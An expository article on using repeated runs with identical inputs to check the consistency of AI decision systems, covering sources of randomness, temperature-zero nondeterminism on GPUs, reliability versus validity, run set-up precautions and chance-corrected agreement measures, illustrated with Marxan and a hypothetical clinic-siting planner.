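# Repeated runs on identical inputs as a consistency check on AI decision systems

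## What a repeated-run check is and what it can show

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to make recommendations, such as which land to protect, which patients to treat, or which of two written answers to prefer. Many of these systems rely partly on chance, so a second run on the same data can produce a different recommendation. A *repeated-run check* tests for this by running the same system several times on identical inputs, without giving any run access to another's results, and comparing the recommendations.

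A *run* is one complete execution of the system on the inputs. It ends in a *recommendation*, which may be a plan, a yes-or-no answer, a label or a ranking. The *adjudicator* is the person who has to act on the results and has the authority to accept, change or reject the recommendations.

In a hypothetical example, a health agency uses an AI planner to choose sites for three new clinics from eight candidates, A to H. Staff run the planner ten times on the same data. Seven runs recommend sites A, B and D, two recommend A, B and E, and one recommends C, F and G. If the staff had run the planner only once, they would have seen one of these plans without knowing that the planner could also recommend the other two.

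Public guidance has begun to recommend repeated-run checks. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) analysed 37 UK and EU documents on the use of AI in public services and found a guide from UK audit offices that recommends running the same prompt several times. The recommendation does not specify a common measure of agreement or what to do when the answers differ.

Engineers have compared duplicated computers for much longer. If two machines running the same calculation produce different outputs, there is a fault, but the mismatch doesn't show which machine is wrong. With three machines, a voting circuit can overrule a single faulty one, as in the Czechoslovak computer SAPO in the 1950s. Sailors had a similar rule for ships' clocks, which was to take one or three but never two. Repeated runs of an AI system differ in two ways. Duplicated computers should match exactly, so any mismatch is a fault,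 but an AI system with built-in randomness will sometimes give different outputs for the same input in normal operation. Voting among three machines also works because hardware faults tend to affect one machine at a time, whereas runs of a single AI system can all make the same mistake from a common cause.

### Where chance enters

An optimiser is a program that searches a large set of options for the one with the best *objective value*, a score the program computes for each option. For example, Marxan, free software that planners used to rezone Australia's Great Barrier Reef, selects parcels of land or sea for a nature reserve. With only 100 parcels there are 2<sup>100</sup> possible selections, a 31-digit number (Serra-Sogas, Kockel and colleagues, *Marxan User Manual*, 2020). That is too many to score one by one, so Marxan usually uses simulated annealing, a method that moves through the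 options partly at random.

ENV761's *Lab 6*, a university exercise on the software, describes the steps. The program starts from a few areas, often random ones, then tries adding others at random and computes the gain or loss in the score each time. Early in the run it accepts additions that are far from ideal, which keeps it from settling on the first decent plan. Later it accepts only those that clearly help. Two runs that make different random moves may therefore finish with different plans. A *seed* is a number that fixes a program's random choices, so two runs with the same seed would normally make the same moves.

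In a trained predictive model, most of the randomness comes from training. Training a neural network starts with random values for its weights, the model's internal numbers, and adjusts them using small batches of training cases in random order. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, held the training data fixed and retrained each of their models 100 times, changing only the seed. They used simulated data and records of heart-attack patients. The neural networks predicted about as well on average as logistic regression, a much simpler statistical model, but their risk estimates for individual patients varied far more between runs. Randomness in training alone could shift a patient's estimate about as much as drawing a new training sample did.

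*Same Model, Different People* (2026) found that retraining a network with a new seed changed between 3.4% and 8.0% of its decisions on four datasets. The random starting weights and the random order of the data seem to matter about equally, according to *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025). Both affected accuracy on unfamiliar cases but not on cases that resembled the training data, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the difference. Other types of model have other sources of randomness. *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* (2025) explains that in a random forest, which combines many decision trees, the seed determines which cases and features go into each tree.

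A model's weights don't change after training, so ten runs of the trained model on the same patient will normally produce the same score. Repeated runs can show how much chance in training affects a recommendation only if each run includes the training.

A language model's answer depends partly on chance. The model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it picks one at random according to those probabilities. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* calls this process sampling. One different token early in an answer can lead to a different argument and a different conclusion. A setting called temperature controls how likely the software is to pick less probable tokens. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token, which in theory removes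 the chance.

Language models can give different answers to identical inputs even at temperature zero. Yorke had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into 21 policy topics, and repeated the task five times at temperature zero without changing anything. On average, any two runs disagreed on 2.78% of the labels, and 65 questions (5.42%) changed label at least once. Higher temperatures bring more variation. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) cites earlier tests in which language models repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature zero but as little as 70% of the time at temperature one.

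### Searches and judgements

What repetition is good for depends on whether anyone can score a recommendation after the system has produced it.

Marxan's recommendations have such a score, which adds up the cost of the chosen parcels, the length of the reserve's boundary and a penalty for each conservation target the plan misses. A lower score is better. Serra-Sogas and colleagues work through a small example with three species to protect. One plan scores 11. Another is cheaper but leaves out a species, so a penalty of 10 brings its score to 18. A third protects all three species at that lower cost and scores 8. The runs here are *searches* for a low-scoring plan, so the planner can keep the third plan however many runs arrived at it.

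More searches can improve the best score but never make it worse. If a single run has probability *p* of finding the best plan, then *n* independent runs find it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For *p* = 0.2, ten runs give about 89%, which is still not a guarantee. According to a US government record on ScienceBase, the "best solution" in one set of Marxan results is only the best-scoring of 100 runs.

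Many recommendations have no score of this kind. For example, no formula can settle which policy topic a parliamentary question belongs to, or which of two essays is better. The runs are then repeated judgements, and an outside observer can see only how far they agree. The best available choice is often the most common answer, which is a much weaker guide than a score.

Bay and Yearick (2026) explain why in *When More Sampling Hurts*. As a language model makes more attempts at a problem, the chance that at least one is right keeps rising. But without a way to recognise the right attempt, a vote among the answers converges on the model's most common answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 20% of runs and one particular wrong answer in 60%. In a thousand runs, the right answer will almost certainly appear, but the wrong one will almost certainly win the vote. Brown and colleagues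 (2024) had already observed this pattern in *Large Language Monkeys*, where the share of problems with at least one correct attempt eventually passed 95%, while the benefit of majority voting levelled off before 100 attempts.

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) measures the difference for a small language model that attempted each problem in a set of school mathematics problems 32 times. It compares several ways of choosing one answer.

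| Way of settling on one answer | Share correct |
|---|---|
| A single attempt | 20.9% |
| Most common of 32 answers | 45.5% |
| Perfect checker picks from 32 | 77.2% |
| Checker with 10% of its verdicts reversed | 53.1% |
| Checker with 30% of its verdicts reversed | 28.7% |
| Checker that looks only at the answer's format | 21.3% |

The lower rows matter as much as the upper ones. Using a perfect checker to choose among the model's attempts gave far better results than taking a vote, but the vote did better than a checker that was wrong 30% of the time. A score that measured the wrong thing, the format, was practically useless, no matter how precisely a computer could calculate it.

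So the line between searches and judgements is not always sharp. An optimiser's score covers only what its designers put into the formula. Serra-Sogas and colleagues stress that Marxan supports decisions rather than making them, since political and social factors that the software leaves out will also shape the final plan. The lowest-scoring plan is the best one Marxan found, as measured by its formula. Whether that formula captures what the people affected want is a judgement that more runs will not help with.

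### Reliability and validity

If a bathroom scale always reads two kilos too high, someone who steps on it ten times in a row gets the same wrong figure each time. The scale has *reliability*, which means getting the same result again under the same conditions, but it lacks *validity*, which means getting the result the task calls for.

The distinction comes from measurement theory, and *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies it to computational systems. One form of reliability the paper discusses is test-retest reliability, meaning whether a measurement stays the same when repeated later, assuming that the thing measured has not changed. If that assumption fails, a different result may reflect a real change in the world. A repeated-run check rules out this explanation because the inputs are identical each time.

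*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses "reliability" more broadly, to cover consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The paper treats consistency, the part closest to reliability in the narrower sense, as separate from accuracy. For example, if a share *p* of the runs on a task succeed, one of its measures defines the system's consistency on that task as (2*p* − 1)², which is 0 when half the runs succeed and 1 when all of them succeed or all of them fail.

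A repeated-run check can measure reliability without any knowledge of the right answer. This is its main attraction, but its main limit is that it cannot show whether consistent answers are correct. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's 2021 book on human judgement, compares this to looking at a shooting target from behind, where the bullet holes are visible but the bull's-eye is not. An observer can see whether the shots are scattered, but not whether a tight cluster is in the right place.

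Some AI systems give consistent but biased answers. Norman and colleagues tested 21 language models as judges that compare pairs of answers. Two of them, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had test-retest reliability above 0.95, where 1 is perfect, but were strongly biased by the order in which the answers appeared. For Qwen 3 8B, one position won about 69% of the comparisons. Each pair appeared in both orders, so the figure should have been close to 50%. A judge that picked the first answer every time would have perfect test-retest reliability but would be useless. The larger and newer models mostly had less of this bias.

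The more consistent of two systems is also not necessarily the more accurate. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compares two small language models that rated the same responses three times each. LLaMA-3-8B was exactly consistent in 97.3% of cases and Qwen2.5-7B in 92.3%, but LLaMA's ratings were further from those of human raters. This result shows that choosing between systems on consistency alone is unsafe, though two models are too few to suggest that consistency harms accuracy.

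### What agreement and disagreement can show

A repeated-run check is better at revealing errors than at ruling them out. If a task has only one right answer and the runs disagree, at least one run must be wrong, even if nobody knows the right answer. The split also limits how many runs can be right. If six of ten runs give the most common recommendation, at most six are right, and if that recommendation is wrong, at most four are.

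Disagreement does not show which runs went wrong, since the majority may have been misled where a lone dissenting run was not. If the task allows several good answers, disagreement does not prove that any run went wrong. Two reserve plans may differ on the map and be equally good in practice, and planners often value Marxan because it gives them several good plans to discuss. Counting the recommendations also does not explain why the runs differed. Chance may have settled a close decision, or the instructions may have been open to more than one reading.

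If all the runs agree, this suggests that chance inside the system has little influence on the recommendation and that another run would probably produce the same one. The evidence is stronger with more runs, and three in agreement are weak evidence. The result applies only to the conditions tested, so a different model, a reworded question or corrected data might still change the recommendation. Agreement also doesn't show that the recommendation is right, because a system with a consistent bias could produce the same wrong recommendation every time.

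For searches, the scores provide information that a count of recommendations doesn't. If several runs from different random starts reach the same best score, that is some reason to think the search has gone far enough, although every run may have missed a better plan. If the best score is still improving with each new run, the search is probably unfinished, and it makes sense to run the optimiser for longer before debating which plan to adopt.

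## Setting up the runs: what to hold fixed and what to change

Anyone who repeats a run has to decide what, if anything, to change between runs. Repeating a run with nothing changed tests the software, while changing the seed tests the influence of chance. Changing the prompt or the model tests choices people made in setting up the system. A team that changes several of these at once cannot tell why its runs disagreed.

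### Four levels of repetition

| What changes between runs | What this tests | What disagreement would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same seed again) | The software and hardware | Something the team does not control affects the result |
| The seed | Chance inside the system | The recommendation depends partly on luck |
| The wording of the prompt, or a setting | Arbitrary choices in the set-up | An equally reasonable set-up could lead elsewhere |
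| The model | The choice of developer | Another developer's model could lead elsewhere |

Only the first two rows keep both the inputs and the configuration (the model, its settings and its instructions) identical, so only they are repeated-run checks in the strict sense.

If an optimiser such as Marxan produces a different plan from the same seed, the staff should find the cause, perhaps a different software version, before interpreting any other results. If the plan is the same, they know the software is reproducible and can move on to new seeds. These two kinds of run are harder to separate with language models, because many commercial services offer no dependable way to set a seed. Sending the same request again therefore usually amounts to a run with a new seed.

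Rewording a prompt is a fair test only if every version asks for the same thing. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires all versions to keep the same task, content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on language models as raters, treats a paraphrase that adds a criterion as a different measuring instrument. For the clinics, "choose three sites" can be reworded as "recommend three sites", but "choose three sites that suit older patients" changes the question by adding a criterion.

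The tutorial also explains that new seeds cannot replace this test, because a wording or model that favours some answers will do so in every run. The effect of wording can be larger than that of chance. In Yorke's experiment, changing the configuration altered 5.0% to 11.6% of labels, while repeating a run unchanged altered 2.78%.

If a team runs each wording only once, it can't tell whether a different answer came from the new wording or from chance. Repeating each wording several times can separate the two effects. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) did this with 15 questions about bird flu. Each model received every question 30 times in its original form, and then 30 times in each of five variants.

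Switching to another developer's model tests the widest range of choices because the training data and methods change too. Models from different developers can still make the same mistakes, so agreement between them is not fully independent evidence.

### Why answers vary at temperature zero

The explanation for variation at temperature zero begins with rounding.

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest, so the order of addition can change a sum. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

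A language model computes the probability of each token from an enormous number of sums. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most of these models, divide long sums into parts and work on the parts at the same time. In 2025 Thinking Machines, an AI company, traced the variation between identical runs to changes in how GPUs divide these sums. A server processes requests from many users together, in batches, because that is faster. The most efficient way to divide a sum depends on the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is. The same question may therefore involve additions in a different order when the server is busy than when it is quiet.

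An identical batch would normally produce identical answers, but users cannot see or control the other requests in their batch. Thinking Machines showed that the variation does not come mainly from the unpredictable order in which parts of a GPU finish their work, which was a common earlier explanation. When it repeated the same large multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the results matched to the last digit. Unpredictable order matters more in training, where *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a Chinese developer's report on its model, names it as a typical source of variation. Retraining a predictive model with the same seed may therefore not reproduce it exactly.

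The rounding differences are tiny, and they change the text only when two tokens are almost equally probable. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) reports one such case 280 tokens into an answer, where a token's score shifted from 24.625 to 24.5 and put a different token first. The request was alone in its batch, so batching is not the only cause of variation, though it is the main one. In this case, the variation stopped when the researchers disabled one software component.

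Since the model chooses each token based on all the previous ones, one changed token can alter everything after it. Thinking Machines asked a large Qwen model about Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 runs were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern when they compared answers generated alone with answers generated in changing batches. The two versions often matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference almost none of their tokens matched position by position.

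Two runs can differ in wording and still give the same recommendation. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on a server, and the model's final answer changed on 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, or 2.5%. Qi and colleagues found that changing the batch altered two of 188 instructions that a model wrote for other software. The effect is larger in models that reason at length before answering, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, because an early rounding difference can lead to a different chain of reasoning.

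Consistency also depends on the type of task. National Law Review's *Same Question, Different Answers* (2025) describes a test that ran legal tasks 1,000 times each on four 2025 models, with settings chosen for maximum consistency. On complex tasks, the models were 97% to 100% consistent when answering multiple-choice questions, but only 17% to 61% consistent when applying the law to new facts. The test counted answers as consistent only if both the reasoning and the outcome matched.

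Many current models do not allow temperature zero. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (Suzuki, 2026) tested seven commercial models, each through two online services, for a total of 14 deployments. The models judged whether documents about blood glucose meters met a stated requirement. Eight deployments rejected temperature zero, and four accepted the setting but ignored it. Each deployment received 70 requests, five times a day on two days. All 14 varied in their output, and 12 changed at least one verdict. Turning down the models' reasoning increased the number of requests with changing verdicts in seven of the eight deployments that allowed it.

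### What exact reproducibility costs

Engineers can remove the effect of batching by making the chip add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. With this change, all 1,000 of Thinking Machines' answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with this method, about 62% longer. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the team behind SGLang, a program for running language models, built on this work. Their version reduced the slowdown to about 34%, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026).

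One user's need for reproducibility can slow down everyone else. In a test by Gond and colleagues, a server handling 11 simultaneous requests produced 931 tokens a second. When one of the 11 required exact reproducibility, the whole batch had to use a slower method, and output fell to 415 tokens a second. Their alternative generates text with the fast method, recomputes it in a fixed order, and redoes any part that doesn't match. It does this extra work only for the requests that need it.

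By November 2026 the slowdown from exact reproducibility had shrunk much further. Xin and colleagues found that existing reproducible modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as normal operation, while their own method took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. One version of Qi and colleagues' method added less than 1% to the running time of a standard set-up. An organisation that runs its own model can now have exact reproducibility with little slowdown, but none of the commercial deployments that Suzuki tested provided it.

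Exact reproducibility is useful for audits. Suzuki built a system that reproduced 776 assessments character for character, even after interruptions and on another machine with the same type of GPU. On a different type of GPU, 30 of 650 verdicts changed although the prompts were identical. If someone edits a document and a verdict changes on the same type of GPU, the edit must be the cause. But agreement between these runs can't show how much chance affects a verdict, because the system will give the same recommendation every time even if two options were almost tied. To measure the effect of chance, a team has to turn sampling back on and use a different seed for each run.

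### Precautions against false agreement

Reusing a seed across runs produces misleading agreement. Many programmers set the seed to 42 out of habit, as Gond and colleagues mention. If the clinic planner had a fixed seed, ten runs would return the same plan ten times. That plan would probably be A, B and D, which seven of the ten original runs recommended, but with an unlucky seed the staff would see unanimous support for C, F and G, which only one recommended. Each run needs its own seed, and the staff should log it so that others can recreate the run.

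Stored answers have the same effect. Some services may store, or *cache*, an answer and return a copy when the same question arrives again, so ten answers come from a single run. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026), in *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, avoided closed commercial models partly because of this risk. Users should turn off caching where they can, and suspect it if long answers match character for character while sampling is on. In Suzuki's study, eight deployments never gave the same full output five times in a day for any of the 70 requests.

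Prompt caching, which stores the model's intermediate calculations on the question but not its answer, is less of a worry. Suzuki found that it did not affect variation in OpenAI's services, though it was linked to variation in one of Google's.

One run can also influence the next through memory. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) tested models that reused their previous answers at temperature zero. Reuse lowered the ratio of distinct outputs to runs from 0.24 to 0.20 for GPT-4o mini and barely changed it for a small Llama model. The effect was small, but it is easy to avoid by starting each run in a new session with memory switched off.

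The same model name can refer to different systems. Yorke used a general name that the provider could point to a newer version, and the unchanged repeats took place about five months after the main experiment, so some of the difference between configurations may reflect changes in the model. Providers may also run the same model at several levels of numerical precision, so *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) kept both the provider and the precision fixed throughout the experiment. In Suzuki's study, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict on four of 70 requests through Anthropic's own service and on none through Amazon's.

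Some services insert the date into the *system prompt*, the hidden instructions that come before the user's question. Two runs on either side of midnight may then have different inputs even though the user typed the same words. In the experiments of *Dating the Model* (2026), outputs were identical when this date stayed fixed.

A good log makes such differences visible. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) recorded the time of the calls, the model names requested and returned, and every setting sent, and listed any setting the provider did not disclose as unknown. The log should also include the full outputs. Yorke lost the raw outputs of 17 configurations when a cloud storage environment was deleted, and could analyse only the eight for which labels and scores survived.

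The case for spreading the runs over several days is less clear, but doing so takes little extra effort and would catch verdicts that change from one day to the next. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) questions the usual assumption that a model behaves the same way at all hours. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) sent the same 100 requests ten times over two days and found that full agreement between batches was about the same within a day (80.5%) as across days (80.0%). But in Suzuki's study, one Gemini model gave the same verdicts throughout each day and then changed one or two of them overnight.

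Where the order of the options should not matter, the team should shuffle them for each run. Norman and colleagues found that some models strongly favour an answer because of its position. If site A always comes first, this bias could push every run towards A, and the agreement could be mistaken for a consistent judgement of A's merits. With only two options, half the runs can use each order. Shuffling changes the input, so disagreement between runs may come from the order or from chance. To separate the two, the team can also run each order several times.

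A team should fix the number of runs and the rule for interpreting them before the first run. Suppose a system is equally likely to recommend either of two plans. Three runs will all agree a quarter of the time. But a team that keeps going until three runs in a row agree will eventually get that result, after seven runs on average. Pinhanez and colleagues avoided this problem by asking each question ten times and counting the model as sure only if at least nine answers matched.

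### Noise in the inputs

These precautions make the inputs identical, but not necessarily accurate. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters for financial advice, using a US survey that asked the same people in 2007 and 2009 how much financial risk they were willing to take. The survey offered four possible answers, and 41% of people chose a different one in 2009.

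The researchers built profiles of 800 of these households, with facts such as age, income and savings. They asked seven language models what percentage of each household's financial assets should be in stocks. Each model saw every household once with the 2007 risk answer and once with the 2009 answer, while all other facts stayed the same. For the first 200 households, the researchers also sent each prompt twice to see how much the advice varied when the prompt was identical.

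| Change between the two requests | Average movement in the recommended stock share, by model |
|---|---|
| None | 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points |
| Retest answer replaces the original | 10.5 to 16.3 points |
| Same, counting only households whose answer changed | 24 to 35 points |

These advisers would have looked fairly steady in a repeated-run check, but the same person, asked the same question on another occasion, could have received very different advice. Setting the temperature to zero had no detectable effect on the movement between the two risk answers, and rewording the prompt changed the size of that movement by at most 2.5 points.

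Some people may have changed their minds, especially since the 2008 financial crisis fell between the two surveys. Bakshi and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 171 people from a European study who had rated their willingness to take risks twice, six months apart and with no crisis in between. The advice moved by 11 to 18 points. This makes the crisis an unlikely explanation, though the result doesn't distinguish careless answers from real changes of attitude. The study also doesn't show that either recommendation was wrong, because there is no agreed right answer for each household.

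More runs on the same profile cannot reveal this problem, since every run receives the same risk answer. The test has to change the doubtful input to another plausible value and compare the effect with how much results vary between unchanged runs. For the clinics, staff could replace the population forecast with others within its margin of error. If the recommended sites change, better data may help more than further runs.

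Warning a model about noisy inputs can have side effects. When Bakshi and colleagues told the models that risk answers were unreliable, most models gave steadier advice, but the average recommendation for clients who had refused all risk rose from 4% stocks to 22%. Asking the client worked better. In a scripted test, the client gave an answer one level away from a previous answer, which moved the advice by 33.5 points on average. The advice moved only 1.9 points when the adviser asked about the difference and the client said it was a mistake. When the client said the change was deliberate, the advice still followed it. Real clients may reply less clearly than the scripted one.

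## Measuring agreement and choosing the number of runs

Before calculating agreement, a team has to decide what counts as the same recommendation. Two teams could look at the same ten clinic plans and correctly report different figures, one 70% and the other 49%, because they counted different things.

### What has to match

The clinic staff could compare the plans from two runs in four ways. They could check whether both name the same three sites, or count how many sites the plans share. They could ignore the sites and compare expected outcomes, such as how far residents would have to travel. Or they could check whether the runs gave the same reasons.

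What to compare across runs depends on what the agency will do next. If it is about to sign three leases at once, only the whole plan matters. If it will open the clinics one at a time, it helps to know which sites almost every run includes. Comparing outcomes makes sense when different plans would serve people equally well, as in a near-tie (two plans' scores differ by less than the uncertainty in those scores). Comparing reasons matters if the agency has to defend its choice in public or in court.

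Stricter tests of agreement give lower figures. In the legal tests that National Law Review described, both the reasoning and the outcome had to match. A test of outcomes alone would probably have found more consistency, and could not have found less.

Some outputs can be compared only after the team sets a rule for what counts as the same answer, for example whether "Queens, New York" matches "New York City". For numbers, such as the share of a client's savings to put in stocks, requiring exact matches is often too strict. It is better to report how widely the values spread, or to treat two values as equal if they fall within a stated tolerance. The team should write these rules before it sees the outputs, because otherwise it can loosen them, perhaps without noticing, until the runs agree.

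### Agreement on a single decision

The *modal share* is the share of runs that give the most common recommendation. Seven of the ten clinic runs chose sites A, B and D, so the modal share is 0.70. *Unanimity* means every run gives the same recommendation.

*Pairwise agreement* is the share of pairs of runs in which both runs give the same recommendation. Ten runs form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs. The seven runs that chose A, B and D form 21 matching pairs, and the two that chose A, B and E form one more. Pairwise agreement is therefore 22/45, or 0.49.

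These measures treat A, B, E and C, F, G as equally different from A, B, D. *Set overlap* gives partial credit for shared sites. Its most common version, the Jaccard index, divides the number of sites that two plans share by the number that appear in at least one of them. A, B, D and A, B, E share two sites out of four, so their overlap is 0.5. C, F, G has an overlap of 0 with both plans because it shares no sites with either. Of the 45 pairs, 22 have an overlap of 1, 14 have 0.5 and nine have 0, for a mean of 0.64. Two plans drawn at random from the eight sites would have an average overlap of 0.26.

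| Measure | Clinic runs | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Modal share | 0.70 | How often a further run would give the leading plan |
| Unanimity | No | Nothing beyond these ten runs |
| Pairwise agreement | 0.49 | How often two further runs would give the same plan |
| Mean set overlap | 0.64 | How similar two further plans would be |

The modal share does not depend on how the other runs divide. If the other three runs had all chosen the same alternative plan, pairwise agreement would rise to 0.53, and if they had chosen three different alternatives, it would fall to 0.47. The modal share would be 0.70 in both cases.

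With few runs, the modal share also tends to overstate consistency, because the team picks the leading answer after seeing the results. Suppose a system is equally likely to answer yes or no. In five runs, one answer must appear at least three times, and the modal share will average 0.69. Pairwise agreement does not have this bias and will average 0.50. Unanimity becomes harder to achieve as the number of runs grows, so a system that is unanimous on 90% of cases in five runs is not necessarily more consistent than one that is unanimous on 85% in ten.

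For a single decision, the adjudicator learns more from the count of seven, two and one than from any of these measures, and the count takes up no more room. Summary figures become necessary when there are hundreds of cases or when every run produces a slightly different plan.

### Counting the parts

The second problem usually arises with Marxan, the conservation planning program. With thousands of parcels to choose from, two runs will seldom select exactly the same set, so exact agreement could be close to zero even when the plans look alike on a map. The program therefore counts how many runs selected each parcel, a figure planners call the *selection frequency*. A guide to CLUZ, a plug-in that connects Marxan to mapping software, lists this as a standard output beside the "best" (lowest-cost) plan. The maps in the US government record on ScienceBase show the selection frequency of every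 hexagon in the planning area over 100 runs.

By default, Marxan does ten independent runs with the same settings. In their manual, Serra-Sogas and colleagues recommend starting a new analysis with about ten runs, to check that the plans meet their conservation targets before using more computing time. Estimating selection frequency generally takes many more runs. They treat a parcel's selection frequency as a sign of how important it is for meeting the targets efficiently.

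The same count for the clinics is:

| Site | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans that include it | 9 | 9 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The disagreement is mostly about the third clinic. Nine runs include both A and B, so the staff could start work on those two sites while they look into D and E. They should still find out why one run rejected all four.

Planners often sort selection frequencies into bands. A Marxan project guide to multi-zone maps labels a parcel "mostly" suited to a use if at least 70% of runs assign it that use, and "frequently" suited between 50% and 70%. If the frequencies for the three zones differ by less than 15%, the parcel is "flexible". An earlier study that the guide cites set the threshold for "mostly" at 60%. These cut-offs are conventions, and a parcel near one of them could change band if the planners repeated the analysis.

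Huang, Poskitt and Shar (2025), in *Bayesian and Multi-Objective Decision Support for Incident Mitigation in Cyber-Physical Systems*, apply the same idea to attacks on power grids, solar inverters and railway signalling. Their program searches repeatedly for sets of countermeasures that make an attack less likely to succeed or cause severe damage while keeping the system available. It counts how often the best sets address each weak point, so that engineers with little time know where to start.

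Combining the most frequently selected parcels does not always produce a good plan. Suppose a rare orchid grows on only two parcels, and protecting either one is enough. If half the runs select one parcel and half select the other, a planner who keeps only parcels selected in more than 70% of runs will leave out the orchid, although every run protected it. A middling frequency can mean that a parcel is unimportant, or that it is one of two good ways to meet an essential target. The planner can distinguish these cases by checking whether the two parcels ever appear in the same plan. It is also safer to score a plan assembled from frequently selected parcels before adopting it, since it may be a combination that no run produced.

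### Correcting for chance

Two runs can agree on most inputs by chance if one decision is much more common than the other. Researchers who review medical literature, for example, begin by screening titles and abstracts, and they reject most of the records. If a screening program rejected 95% of records at random, two runs would both reject a record 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the time and both accept one 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time, so they would agree on 90.5% of records.

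A *chance-corrected coefficient* measures how far agreement exceeds this baseline:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A chance-corrected agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, so two screeners that answer at random score 0. *Fleiss' kappa* estimates the agreement expected by chance by pooling the answers from all runs and cases, then summing the squares of each category's share. *Krippendorff's alpha* does nearly the same, with a small adjustment for the number of answers. It can also be used when some runs are missing, and on an ordered scale it can count "agree" and "strongly agree" as a smaller disagreement than "agree" and "disagree".

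In *Reproducibility of AI Recommendations During Title-Abstract Screening*, presented in November 2026, Sharma, Kamboj and colleagues had an OpenAI model screen 1,523 records from a completed literature review in two sets of five runs. The runs were back to back in one set and four hours apart in the other.

| Runs that agreed on a record | Back to back | Four hours apart |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 90.2% | 90.9% |
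| Four of five | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Three of five | 4.7% | 3.6% |

The time between runs made almost no difference. In the back-to-back runs, about 149 records received both verdicts at least once, and the changes went in both directions. Sharma and colleagues also report that three of the five runs gave identical decisions for every record. If this means only that at least three verdicts matched on each record, it would be true of any five runs, because five yes-or-no verdicts always include three that match.

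They conclude that reproducibility was high, but that depends on the share of records the model accepted, which their abstract does not give. The back-to-back results imply that two runs agreed on about 95% of records on average. If the model accepted 20% of records, chance alone would produce 68% agreement and Fleiss' kappa would be about 0.85. If it accepted 5%, kappa would be only about 0.49, and five runs that each accepted 5% of records at random would have been unanimous on 77% of them. The second case would worry a reviewer much more, because much of the agreement would be on records that no one would have included anyway.

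Chance correction needs several cases, because expected agreement is calculated by comparing cases with each other. For a single decision, Krippendorff's alpha is zero however the runs divide, or undefined if they are unanimous. The clinic staff can instead treat each of the eight sites as a separate yes-or-no question. Two runs then agree on 77% of the sites on average. Since each run selects three of the eight sites, chance would give 53% agreement, and Fleiss' kappa is 0.51. This figure is only a rough guide because the eight answers are not independent, since a run that selects site E has one fewer place for site D.

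In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, Huang and Lee (2026) asked three language models to predict how 340 people had answered two questions about vaccines in a US survey, and ran each prediction ten times. Alpha across the ten runs was between 0.97 and 0.98 on both questions for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. For GPT-5.4-mini, it was 0.77 on one question and 0.60 on the other, which asked whether vaccines are safe.

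Because alpha corrects for chance agreement, 0.60 reflects higher raw agreement than it may suggest. GPT-5.4-mini's most common answer to that question was "strongly agree" for 68% of people and "agree" for the rest. If single runs were split the same way, chance would produce 56% agreement, and an alpha of 0.60 would correspond to raw agreement of about 83%. Someone who saw only the 83% would probably have thought the model fairly dependable. The steadier models were not always right, though. Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted that 34% of people would disagree that vaccines are safe, when only 4% did.

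Statisticians define chance agreement in more than one way, and the choice can change how reliable a judge appears. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026) compared an AI judge with a panel of human experts, not with repeated runs of the same judge. The judge matched the experts' majority on 150 of 200 judgements (75%). The paper reports this as 0.687 on Gwet's AC1, which assumes less chance agreement than kappa does when one answer dominates. The experts had preferred the same system in 79.5% of their judgements. If the judge's verdicts divided in the same proportions, a kappa-style correction would put chance agreement at 65% and give a coefficient of about 0.28.

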